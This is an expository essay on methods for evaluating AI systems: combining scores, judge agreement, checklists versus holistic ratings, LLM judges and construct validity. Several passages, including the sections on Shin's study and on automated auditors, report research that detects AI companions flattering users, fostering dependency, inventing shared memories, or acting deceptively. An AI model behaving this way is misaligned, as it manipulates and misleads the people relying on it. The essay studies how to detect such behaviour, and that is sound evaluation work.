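A more deliberate composite appears in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026), which compares methods of training models to be helpful, harmless and honest. It reports a win rate, a safety score, a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness, and an "overall alignment score" in a column headed "Avg". If the overall score is a plain average of the other three, as the heading suggests, each has a weight of one third.

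Even a plain average of these three measures involves some decisions. A lower safety score is better, so evaluators have to reverse or subtract it before averaging, or more harm would raise the average. A win rate is the share of comparisons that a system wins, so it depends on the opponent. Equal weights imply that ten more points on the win rate make up for ten more points of harm, which few readers would accept without knowing what harm the test involved.

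### The case for many small tests

There is still a good argument for combining scores. Ability benchmarks such as MMLU usually cover many narrow subjects. Tests of a broad tendency such as honesty more often target the whole property directly with similar scenarios, partly because there are no existing honesty exams to draw on. A system could pass such a test and still behave dishonestly in kinds of situations the test left out.

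An evaluator can instead measure many low-level tendencies, such as inventing a source, hiding a mistake under pressure, or agreeing with a user who is wrong, and then combine the scores. She can weight each scenario by how often it arises in use. If a system does well across varied tests, she has better reason to think its training produced a general tendency rather than just good answers to one type of question. She should also report how much the scores vary. If a system is honest in ordinary conversation but not under pressure, two separate rates will be more useful than their average.

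*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) evaluated 37 alignment behaviours within a single framework and found that they form a general factor, which would make an average easier to interpret. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found three factors instead, though the two studies covered different behaviours and used different tests. Using a single framework can also inflate a general factor, because scores that share a method tend to agree for that reason alone.

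I think the argument is convincing about coverage, as an evaluator should run many varied tests.

 The argument is weaker as a reason to publish the average on its own, because the separate results cost nothing more to report.

### The case against one overall number

Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, ask what it would take to build a "moralometer" that ranks people from worse to better. They list four conceptual requirements. There must be general facts about how good a person is overall, and the instrument must pick out the right characteristics, weigh them correctly, and apply clearly and consistently to everyone. They doubt that any instrument could meet all four to most theorists' satisfaction.

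The requirement about weighing applies most directly to composite scores. A \$20 bill is worth exactly two \$10 bills, but virtues have no such exchange rate. Sun and Schwitzgebel ask whether Tara, who is stingy but fair, is more moral than Nicholle, who is generous but plays favourites. There may be no fact about how much generosity makes up for a given amount of unfairness, in which case generosity and fairness are *incommensurable*.

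Leaving the weights to judges doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, Abigail is more compassionate and fair than Chien-Ho but less pure and less respectful of authority. A judge who cares only about compassion and fairness ranks Abigail higher, while a judge who counts all four virtues equally ranks Chien-Ho higher. Both may have observed the same behaviour accurately. Fixed criteria make the weights visible and apply them to everyone alike, but may be wrong for some groups or situations. An evaluator choosing between a rubric and a holistic judgement faces the same trade-off, which is separate from how much judges agree when using each method.

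Sun and Schwitzgebel accept that overall goodness could fit a formative model, as a summary of virtues that don't correlate at all. The lack of a single underlying trait would therefore not rule out overall goodness, but someone would still have to justify the choice of virtues and their weights.

They conclude that often no single weighting is best, but rough comparisons are still possible. For example, Stalin was clearly worse than Martin Luther King, whatever virtues and vices each had. For the two assistants, the gap between 0.767 and 0.750 is too small to mean much, since reasonable weights can reverse it. By contrast, an assistant that scored 0.8 on every part would beat B under all four rules.

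The argument is also somewhat weaker when the purpose is narrow. Sun and Schwitzgebel say that the difficulties are less severe for specific traits such as honesty, and a buyer can sometimes measure different faults in the same unit by estimating their consequences. Suppose advisers estimate that an incorrect reply costs a tenant \$200 on average, and that an unclear or incomplete one costs \$40 in wasted time. Ignoring any interaction between faults, A's failures cost $0.5 \times 200 + 0.1 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 40 = 108$ dollars per reply and B's cost 70. A critic can check the reasoning behind these weights. However, using them means counting a dollar lost by a poor tenant as equal to a dollar lost by a rich one, which is another value judgement.

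### Keeping the parts separate

An evaluator can avoid weights by publishing a *profile*, which lists the score for each part. If one product is at least as good on every part and better on one, the choice is easy. But A and B each score higher than the other on some part, so readers have to choose between them. A profile works well when readers have different needs, but an authority that must sign one contract will end up weighing the parts anyway, perhaps without writing down how.

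Setting a minimum for each part stops a high score on one part from hiding a low score on another. With a minimum of 0.7, only B qualifies. With 0.5 both do, and with 0.8 neither does, so the result now depends on the choice of threshold, as it depended on the weights before. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of AI ethics principles from 257 articles and found that many lacked guidance for setting meaningful thresholds. A small shortfall can also decide the result, since a product that scores 0.69 on one part fails a minimum of 0.7 however good the rest is. Some fairness criteria conflict mathematically, so it may be impossible for any system to meet every minimum for fairness.

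A *veto* gives this power to only one part. The authority could reject any assistant that scores below 0.7 for correctness and rank the others by their average. This makes sense when failure on one part makes the others worthless or dangerous, as it might when an assistant explains the wrong law clearly and completely. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra looks similar, since the model's greater persistence did not make up for its other failures.

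All these methods start from averages over many replies, but each tenant depends on the one reply she gets. Between 30% and 50% of A's replies could be all three of clear, complete and correct, depending on how often its failures fall on the same replies. For B, the range is 25% to 75%. To find the real figures, the evaluator has to score all three parts on the same replies and keep the results for each reply.

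## How far judges agree on parts and on wholes

Scoring every part of every reply is worth the effort only if different judges give roughly the same scores. People often recommend rubrics because they assume judges agree more about parts than about an overall impression. This is often true, but there are many exceptions. Judges tend to agree when the written rule and the record are enough to determine the answer, and splitting a property into yes-or-no items doesn't always make them enough.

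### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two housing advisers each mark the same 100 replies as legally correct or not. Both pass 88, both fail 2, and they split on the other 10. They agree on 90% of the replies, but two people who passed nearly everything would agree most of the time without reading a word. *Kappa*, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

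Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each passed replies at random at her usual rate. If the 10 split replies divide evenly, each adviser passed 93 and failed 7, so $p_e = 0.93^2 + 0.07^2 \approx 0.87$ and kappa is $0.03/0.13$, or about 0.23. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate. The low figure is fair because, of the 12 replies that at least one adviser failed, both failed only 2.

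If the advisers had both passed 45 replies and both failed another 45, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on how common failures are, as well as on how carefully people judge. Kappa for refusals may be low partly because the test set contained few of them, so an evaluator should publish the raw counts too.

Ordinary kappa penalises every disagreement equally. That is too harsh for a scale with ordered levels, so evaluators often use *quadratically weighted* kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. On a four-point scale, a one-step disagreement is penalised a ninth as much as a three-step one. For numerical scores, evaluators use correlations, including the intraclass correlation (ICC). Some versions of the ICC are lower when one judge is consistently more generous than another.

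### Which items judges agree on

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies that language models give with and without an assigned role, such as cardiologist. An LLM judge scored the replies on yes-or-no checklists written for each task. Three people then applied the same checklists to 100 pairs of replies, without knowing which reply in a pair was written with the role, and made 2,443 judgements. Agreement among the three people had a kappa of 0.619, and agreement between the LLM judge and each person had kappas of 0.693, 0.596 and 0.700.

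Agreement differed greatly between criteria, which these overall figures do not show. Agreement between the judge and each person was good for expert depth (0.755 to 0.784) and for whether a procedure was complete (0.727 to 0.784). It was much lower for suitable tone and genre (0.360 to 0.544) and for keeping a consistent style across a conversation (0.064 to 0.514). The people also agreed weakly with one another on those two criteria. All the items were yes-or-no questions, so a checklist format was not enough to produce agreement.

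Judges did not always agree most on the criteria that sound most factual. Agreement was among the highest on whether a reply reflected the perspective and values of its assigned role (0.765 to 0.828). Ji and colleagues suggest that the role gave judges something explicit to compare the reply with. Agreement on whether a reply invented details was only moderate (0.491 to 0.632), because judges had to decide whether the prompt supported a detail well enough, and the rubric did not require them to look anything up.

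A second set of figures seems to favour composite properties outright. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework for scoring with LLM judges and a test set of 100 chatbot conversations. A second round of annotation on 50 of them agreed with the original labels at 0.777 for helpfulness, 0.622 for factual accuracy and 0.506 for response length. At face value, people judge helpfulness more reliably than factual accuracy.

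But the three numbers are not comparable. Helpfulness has a four-point scale and quadratic weights, so near misses lower the score only slightly. Factual accuracy is a yes-or-no item and response length has three unordered categories, and both use ordinary kappa. For example, an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, labeled all 100 conversations, and its weighted kappa with the reference labels was 0.625 for helpfulness, close to its ordinary kappa of 0.642 for factual accuracy. It matched the exact helpfulness label only 38 times, though, and ordinary kappa calculated from the same counts is about 0.21.

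A language model wrote the conversations, and the original labels came from that process, so the exercise also did not test agreement between people. Rao and Callison-Burch call the second round an audit of label stability. The sample of 50 also leaves a wide margin of error. For a yes-or-no item with equal numbers of passes and failures, 80% agreement on 50 replies gives a kappa of 0.6, plus or minus about 0.22.

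The names of the items are also misleading. "Response length" was a judgement of whether the reply was too brief, too verbose or about right, which depends on what the user needed, and not a word count. Disagreements about factual accuracy typically arose because an omission was counted as a factual gap in one annotation but not in the other. A written rule on omissions might remove many of these disagreements, but it would be hard to write a rule for how long a reply to a worried tenant should be.

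Rao and Callison-Burch also had two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, check research reports against detailed lists of requirements. The judges agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the items that asked for critical analysis, compared with 21.5% overall. The highest disagreement rate was 36.7%, for items with a numerical threshold, which ought to be easy to observe. Only 30 verdicts were on items of this type, and a keyword search sorted the items into types, so this result is only a reason to check such items.

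Training doesn't reliably produce agreement when categories overlap. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks as expressing an emotion, a moral judgement of a person or an appreciation of a thing, though one sentence can do two of these at once. The students had practised in class with written guidelines but did not reach high agreement.

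### What adding items does

A rubric can be reliable even if its items are not. Suppose several items measure the same thing, each with a reliability of $r$. That means a share $r$ of the variation in an item's scores reflects real differences between replies and the rest is error. When an evaluator adds up $k$ such items, the variance from real differences grows with $k^2$, because those differences all push in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only with $k$. The reliability of the total is therefore

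$$R = \frac{k^2 r}{k^2 r + k(1-r)} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of $2/2.6$, or about 0.77, for the total of five items that each have a reliability of 0.4. The same formula gives the increase in reliability from averaging several judges.

The formula assumes that all the items measure the same thing. If the five items measured unrelated parts of an index, real differences would partly cancel along with the errors, and the total would have a reliability of only 0.4. Most helpfulness rubrics probably fall between these two cases, since correct replies are often, but not always, clear.

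The reliability of 0.77 for the five-item total also assumes that errors are independent across items. A single LLM judge biased toward confident prose may overrate the same reply on every item. If the five items share half of their error variance, the total's reliability falls to 0.53. Adding more items scored by the same judge can't remove this shared error.

Studies of scoring are consistent with a gain from adding up scores for parts, and with limits to that gain. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which scored students' written answers, differences in performance between criteria tended to even out in the summed score. The human raters never gave an overall score directly, so this is evidence for adding up parts, not for holistic judgement. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) compared five LLMs with a human expert who appraised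 published studies. When total scores used only items on which the models and the expert had agreed well, the models' rankings correlated substantially with the expert's. With only low-agreement items, some correlations were close to zero or negative.

### Rubrics and overall ratings with LLM judges

One argument for separate scores comes from research on human raters, who let a good impression of one quality raise their ratings of others (the *halo effect*). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives this as a reason for showing an LLM judge one criterion at a time. Asking for several scores in one reply may not prevent the effect, because the whole rubric is still in the judge's prompt.

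*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) offers some support for this practice. It reports that models tended to agree better with human assessors of graduate students' essays when the models scored each criterion in a separate step. However, that comparison is between two ways of using a rubric, so it does not show whether a rubric works better than a single overall rating.

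*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tests that more closely. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored school essays and replies to instructions using both kinds of rubric. The paper measures their agreement with people by Kendall's $\tau$, which runs from −1 to 1 and is based on how often two sets of scores put a pair of texts in the same order.

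On one set of argumentative essays, GPT-4o's overall ratings had an agreement of 0.437 with human ratings. Its agreement on five separate criteria ranged from 0.472 to 0.554 when the prompt included examples and extra context, and from 0.362 to 0.497 when it didn't. Llama's overall ratings had an agreement of 0.576, slightly higher than its agreement on any separate criterion with any version of the prompt (0.477 to 0.559). The better format therefore depended on the judge, and for GPT-4o the wording of the rubric mattered about as much as whether it was split into criteria.

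The essay comparison is imperfect because the two rubrics cover somewhat different qualities. The separate criteria include conventions such as spelling, which raters are supposed to ignore when they use the overall rubric. The data on instructions don't have this problem, because both rubrics cover the same requirements. Across the whole study, Huynh and colleagues found that giving judges simpler prompts did not guarantee better agreement, and that LLM judges agreed more with people on material where people agreed with one another.

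Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, compared three policies: no checklist, a checklist for every reply, and a checklist only where ten repeated judgements made without a checklist had disagreed. They tested eight LLM judges and six ways of generating checklists. When judges picked the better of two replies, the selective policy produced a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and generation method. Using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges.

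When the judges scored each reply from 1 to 5, selective use produced no significant improvement in any combination. One possible reason is that the three experts' own scores were not very consistent, correlating at only 0.353 on the easier half of the material and 0.519 on the harder half. Many checklist items that correlated poorly with the experts' scores also overlapped with criteria that people had written. A low correlation may therefore mean that the experts applied their own criteria inconsistently, not that the items were bad.

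*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) appears to favour overall ratings more strongly. Models agreed with people most on a set of essays with one overall score, while the best model reached only 0.321 on a set with six separate scores. But the two sets contained different essays, which may explain the gap. Overall, the evidence supports using checklists to choose between two replies when the judge wavers, but gives little reason to expect that checklists alone will improve absolute scores.

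### Expert examiners in medicine

Medical schools have compared these formats for much longer, usually checklists against an expert's *global rating*. The examiner watches a trainee treat a patient or a mannequin and fills in both. People introduced checklists partly to make examiners more consistent, but the results have been mixed.

In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the checklist had poor reliability and was the weakest of three formats. The global rating correlated at 0.85 with a nine-item scale of broader competencies, but at only 0.19 with the checklist. Similarly, in *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation*, a small study, two surgical assessors' average scores had an ICC of 0.575 on a task checklist and 0.820 on a general scale of technical skill.

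*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* had the opposite result. Among 45 physicians performing heart scans, the checklist was more reliable than the global rating. The paper suggests that the checklist may have done well because its items had five points, whereas most checklists use yes-or-no items. All the physicians scanned the same healthy person, which also removed differences between patients.

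*Ready to run the wards?* compared the formats on four tasks performed by 24 medical students. The figures are rank correlations between raters.

| Task | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Physical examination | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Presenting a case | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Inserting a cannula | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Agreement between raters depended more on the task than on the form. Raters agreed about inserting a cannula whichever form they used, and disagreed about history-taking on both. With 24 students, the differences within each row are too small to support a general preference for either form.

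These results show that experts' holistic judgements can be at least as reliable as a checklist. An experienced examiner may recognise a sound approach that the checklist leaves out. The results are weaker evidence about raters without that experience, who may not share an idea of what a good performance is. If the housing authority employs experienced advisers, it should at least test their overall ratings before paying for a 20-item form.

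### A judge that agrees with itself

The easiest way to check an LLM judge is to have it repeat a judgement. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges gave each reply an overall rating ten times, at a setting that allows their output to vary. At least one rating in five differed from the most common one for that reply. An evaluator who collects a single rating may therefore see a difference between two systems that a second run would reverse.

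A judge can also be very consistent and still disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 replies from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of replies, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their average scores correlated with people's at only 0.275 and 0.340. Llama also scored replies 23 points too high on average.

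The nine human annotators agreed unusually closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a combined reliability of 0.996, the same as Tiwari's reported ICC, so noisy human scores can't explain the judges' poor results. The study shows that a judge can be self-consistent and still disagree with people, but both judges are small and old by current standards, so it doesn't show that this usually happens.

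Asking the same model several times and taking a majority vote mostly removes random variation. In the tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, repeated verdicts from one model agreed 86% to 98% of the time, compared with 61.9% for judges from three different families. Gemini's accuracy on the factual item was 90.0% with one vote, three votes or five. Combining different models isn't necessarily better either. A panel of Gemini and two weaker judges matched the exact label 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone.

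Evaluators often treat agreement between people as the upper limit for an LLM judge. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), for example, the judge agreed with the consensus of three raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. The paper treats that level of agreement as a practical limit for a subjective rubric. But the comparison favors the judge, because it was compared with a consensus, which is more reliable than a single rater.

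If three raters correlate at 0.5 with one another, a fourth rater of the same quality would correlate at about 0.61 with their average. A judge that correlated at only 0.5 with that average would therefore be worse than a fourth human rater. A fairer test compares the judge with each rater separately, as Ji and colleagues did.

### One reply, two correct labels

Two judges can also disagree because they are answering different questions. Many evaluations use a prompt designed to induce a behaviour, such as flattery, and label every resulting reply as an example of it. *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) distinguishes *exposure* (whether the reply was written under such a prompt) from *manifestation* (whether the behaviour appeared in the reply). The experimenter knows the exposure label for certain because they chose the prompt, but manifestation requires a judgement about the reply.

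The study used three models to write 720 replies as a simulated companion. Half came from prompts that encouraged agreeing with the user too readily, making the user dependent, or inventing shared memories. The other half came from matched neutral prompts. An automatic judge found the intended behaviour in only 61.4% of the replies meant to show it. Labelling replies by their prompts would therefore have counted many unremarkable replies as bad behaviour.

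Shin compared two ways of detecting the behaviour in these replies. The first used a small "auditor" model with 146 million parameters. A simple statistical classifier gave each reply a continuous score based on the auditor's internal representation of it, and Shin always tested the classifier on replies from a model left out of its training. The second used a large frontier model, which read each reply and answered yes or no.

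He scored both by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive reply a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same replies, the auditor did better on exposure (0.804 to 0.718) and the frontier judge did better on manifestation (0.811 to 0.690).

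Part of that reversal came from the output format. A yes-or-no answer creates many ties because a confident yes counts the same as an uncertain one. Shin therefore repeated the comparison in two ways. In one, he asked the judge a separate question about each target and used its probability of answering yes. In the other, he reduced the auditor's score to a yes or no.

| Format | Exposure: auditor | Exposure: judge | Manifestation: auditor | Manifestation: judge |
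|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's score, judge's yes or no | 0.804 | 0.718 | 0.690 | 0.811 |
| Continuous scores from both | 0.804 | 0.834 | 0.690 | 0.958 |
| Yes or no from both | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.660 | 0.811 |

When the formats matched, the two detectors were statistically indistinguishable on exposure, and the frontier judge was clearly ahead on manifestation. Whether the ranking reversed therefore depended on the format, but the choice of target shifted the gap between the detectors by 0.169 to 0.237 in all three comparisons. A claim that one detector is better at finding sycophancy is incomplete unless it specifies both the format and the target.

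The two detectors also made different mistakes. The judge missed 64 of the 225 replies labelled as showing the behaviour, and the auditor caught 37 of those. Accepting a flag from either detector raised the share caught from 71.6% with the judge alone to 88.0%, but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 98.8% to 61.3%. The combination would therefore suit a first screening better than a final verdict.

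The results need confirmation. The study has one author and covers three behaviours and three models, one of which produced only 15 replies that showed the behaviour. An automatic judge supplied the manifestation labels, so the frontier judge's lead may partly reflect similar tendencies in two large models. Shin says that labels checked by people are the decisive next step. The auditor, unlike the judge, was also trained on similar material. The basic point about two targets does not depend on which detector performs better.

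### Automated auditors

Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in 2025, uses one language model to play the users and tools in a conversation with the system under test, and another to grade the transcript on many traits, such as deception and sycophancy. Tools of this kind can cover far more situations than a team of people could. But each trait is composite, so an overall figure for the grader's agreement with people is weak evidence of their agreement on any one trait.

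The study by Ji and colleagues suggests that traits which depend on a whole conversation are harder to grade. Its judge graded whether a model kept to earlier commitments and whether the model's style stayed consistent. The judge's agreement with people was 0.425 to 0.571 on commitments and fell as low as 0.064 on style. Agreement was low partly because people differed over how strictly a model had to keep to what it had said earlier.

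Ji and colleagues then rescored 200 pairs of replies with judges from three other families. Assigning a role still improved expert depth with every judge. But the effect on the correctness of domain claims changed sign between judges, even though the original judge had agreed well with people on that criterion (0.692 to 0.795). So even when a judge agrees well with people on individual items, another judge may not reproduce a small difference it finds between two systems.

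Human judgment is not always a better standard either. In earlier work that Shin reports, nine raters read the text of 29 sessions and judged whether a model had completed a behaviour. They agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.130), and the majority missed every session in which the model had completed it. An LLM judge trained to agree with these raters would have learned to miss the behaviour too. Only a tenth rater, who could also see the log of the model's tool calls, came close to the true rate.

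Even refusals can be difficult to grade from a transcript. On 32 sessions whose correct labels came from tool logs, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.66 and a Claude Opus model reached 0.42. The sample is too small to rank the two. An evaluator who uses an automated auditor should separately check each trait that matters to her decision, and give human raters the same logs as the judge.

### Choosing a judge, a scale and a number of items

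For the housing authority, a sensible pilot might go as follows:

1. *Find out why people disagree.* Two advisers score about 50 replies separately and then discuss each disagreement. If the rule left something out, such as whether an omission counts as an error, the evaluator amends it and tries again on new replies. If the advisers want different things for tenants, more detailed wording won't help, and she should report the disagreement.

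2. *Compare candidate judges with each person.* She calculates agreement separately for each item and sets it beside the agreement between the advisers. She also runs each LLM judge several times, and checks whether judges from different developers put the products in the same order.

3. *Use a short scale.* Yes or no works when a rule settles the answer. Where partial success matters, a few levels with written descriptions are better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that LLM judges agreed best with people on one from 0 to 5, although the pooled results hid differences between tasks. She should also check that the judge uses the whole scale. Gemini called 64 of the 100 conversations in *Autorubric* "very helpful", a label that only 20 had in the reference set.

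4. *Estimate how many items she needs.* Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives $k = R(1-r)/[r(1-R)]$. If items have a reliability of 0.4, a total reliability of 0.8 takes six comparable items and 0.9 takes 14. She then measures the reliability of the actual total, because shared errors or unrelated parts will make it lower. An unreliable item about something essential, such as legal correctness, needs rewriting rather than deleting.

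5. *Collect an overall rating on the same replies.* If experts agree on it as well as they do on the total, it may be the cheaper way to rank products. She will still want some separate items if a developer has to fix the faults. As the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out, a single number does not explain what was wrong with the reply.

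## Testing whether a score measures the property it names

Two housing advisers and an LLM judge may agree on nearly every reply because all three treat a confident tone as a sign that the reply gets the law right. Their scores would then mostly measure how confident the replies sound. Agreement shows that a score is reliable, but an evaluator needs other kinds of evidence to show that it has construct validity, meaning that it measures the property it names.

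### Agreement through a shared cue

*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were to each other. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of ratings correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters had exchanged contact details. Part of the agreement between ChatGPT and the human raters came from a shared mistake, because both treated negation as a sign of rejection when it weakly predicted attraction in these transcripts.

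Errors can also distort comparisons between groups. In another study that Pita reports, language models labelled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 categories that sociologists had developed. In ten categories, the best model's errors varied with interviewees' characteristics, such as refugee status. For educational ambition, the errors created a difference between groups that was not in the interviews. When a model was trained on the sociologists' own labels, its errors varied with interviewees' characteristics in only one category, so the difficulty of the task cannot explain the language models' pattern of errors.

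To check whether a model relies on a shortcut, an evaluator can build cases where following the cue gives the wrong answer. One team did this with models that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The models had learned to answer yes when the two sentences shared most of their words. On cases where this shortcut failed, their accuracy fell below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing and 97% for people. The housing authority could similarly give its judge confident replies that misstate the law and hesitant replies that state it correctly.

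Pita proposes a more systematic check called *grain calibration*. The evaluator splits a property into yes-or-no questions taken from its theory, and the model answers each one and quotes the words that justify its answer. For example, a text expresses moral concern about harm if it presents a being as suffering, treats the suffering as morally relevant and takes a stance on it. A formula fitted to human labels then combines the answers. If the formula puts nearly all the weight on whether the text presents a being as suffering, a clinical report of an injury could count as moral concern. The paper contains no experiment, so the method still needs testing. Because the formula is fitted to human labels, a cue that both people and the model rely on could still affect the score.

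### A repeatable score of something else

Consistency between runs is even weaker evidence than agreement with people. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, used the European Commission's public consultation on AI regulation, in which 348 respondents submitted a text and answered survey questions. A language model read each text five times and scored it from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of explainability. The scores were almost identical across the five runs, with intraclass correlations above 0.99. But they correlated with the respondents' survey answers at only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

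The model was prompted to judge whether the text talked about safety risks, while survey respondents reported how concerned they were about them. Respondents also had different reasons to emphasise a risk in public. Relative to other respondents, business associations expressed much more concern in their texts than in the survey, and public authorities expressed less.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat the survey as the truth, since its wording and scale also affect the answers. The model may have measured public emphasis on AI risks quite well. A researcher who used its scores to measure reported concern would still be mistaken, and repeating the runs would not reveal the mistake.

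Many researchers test a score mainly by checking whether it agrees with human labels or another tool. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 tasks in which researchers used language models to measure social concepts, drawn from 27 papers in eight leading journals. The researchers had checked about three quarters of the tasks this way and had not validated eight of them at all. For 28 of the other 42, they had only one kind of evidence. In one case, the human labels covered 50 of 68,000 posts.

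### What 29 reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

AI benchmarks have similar weaknesses. In *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences.

| What the reviewers recorded | Share |
|---|---|
| The paper defined the phenomenon it measured | 78.2% of benchmarks |
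| The definition was contested | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| The phenomenon had several parts | 61.2% of benchmarks |
| The paper gave evidence or arguments that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% of benchmarks |
| The paper used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% of benchmarks |

About 37% of all the benchmarks therefore had a contested definition and another 22% had none. The total, 59%, is more than the "nearly half" that Voudouris and colleagues took from the review. The percentages are approximate because deciding whether a definition is contested takes judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52.

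The 53.4% figure also includes papers that merely argued that their design reflected what users want. Only 35.2% of papers compared their benchmark with others that measured something similar, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, state what the definition leaves out, and measure any parts separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. If a benchmark requires a strict answer format, for example, test separately whether models can produce it.
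3. Choose questions that represent the whole task, for instance by random or stratified sampling.
4. If the questions come from an older benchmark or exam, report its limitations and compare results on the two versions.
5. Check whether models may have seen the questions in training, and keep some questions private.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors to find out whether models failed for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon.
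8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure, how it relates to real uses, and how it differs from similar benchmarks.

The review did not test whether benchmarks that follow this advice predict anything better. The advice mostly helps readers see what a benchmark's designers assumed. The tests below check whether those assumptions hold.

### Coverage of the parts

The evaluator can begin by comparing the test with the definition, part by part. *Content validity* is evidence that a test covers all the important parts of a property. If the authority's definition of helpfulness includes advice on deposits, repairs and evictions, and no test question mentions evictions, the score cannot support a claim about helpfulness to tenants. Many questions on a topic outside the definition would also count against the score.

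A test can cover the right topics but only a narrow range of each. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 27.0% included questions chosen because they were readily available, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

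Coverage matters most for a formative property, because you can't tell from correlations that one of its parts is missing. But good coverage does not show that the scoring is sound. A test with many questions about evictions is a poor test of legal correctness if the judge gives higher scores to confident replies.

### Correlation with other measures of the same property

*Convergent validity* is evidence that different measures of the same property agree. The authority might compare its judge's clarity scores with tenants' results on a comprehension quiz. The two methods should have as little in common as possible, because two judges using the same prompt may share its faults. A low correlation, after allowing for random error, is evidence against at least one of the measures.

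Suppose each score is a true value plus an independent error. The errors make both sets of scores more variable without making them vary together, so they lower the correlation. If the true values correlate at $\rho$ and the measures have reliabilities $R_x$ and $R_y$, the expected correlation between the scores is

$$r_{xy} = \rho\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

This is the *attenuation* formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.7, the scores will correlate at $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.35}$, or about 0.47. Even if the true correlation were 1, scores with those reliabilities would correlate at only 0.59. A correlation of 0.47 between two short, noisy tests is therefore quite good evidence that they measure the same property. Between two tests with reliabilities of 0.95, it would be a sign that they measure different things.

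Dividing an observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_x R_y}$ gives an estimate of the true correlation, which can help an evaluator judge whether unreliability plausibly explains a low observed value. In the consultation study, the model's scores for concern about rights correlated with the survey at 0.18. If the true correlation were 0.8 and the model's scores had a reliability of 0.99, the survey answers would have to be almost pure noise, with a reliability of about 0.05. Random error alone is therefore not a believable explanation, though answers bunched at the top of the scale could also have lowered the correlation.

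The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same judge scores both tests and favours long replies, its errors will raise the correlation, and correcting for attenuation will exaggerate it further. A corrected correlation above 1 is a sign that the errors are related or that the evaluator has underestimated a reliability.

### Low correlation with measures of other properties

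A new honesty test might correlate well with an older one because both reward knowledge. To rule this out, the evaluator needs *discriminant validity*, which is evidence that a score does not correlate too strongly with measures of different properties. If the new test's scores correlate as strongly with knowledge tests as with other honesty tests, there is reason to doubt that it measures honesty.

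The consultation study provides an example. Each row of the table shows how one of the model's scores correlated with the three survey answers.

| Model's score from the text | Survey: safety | Survey: rights | Survey: explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rights | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Explainability | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

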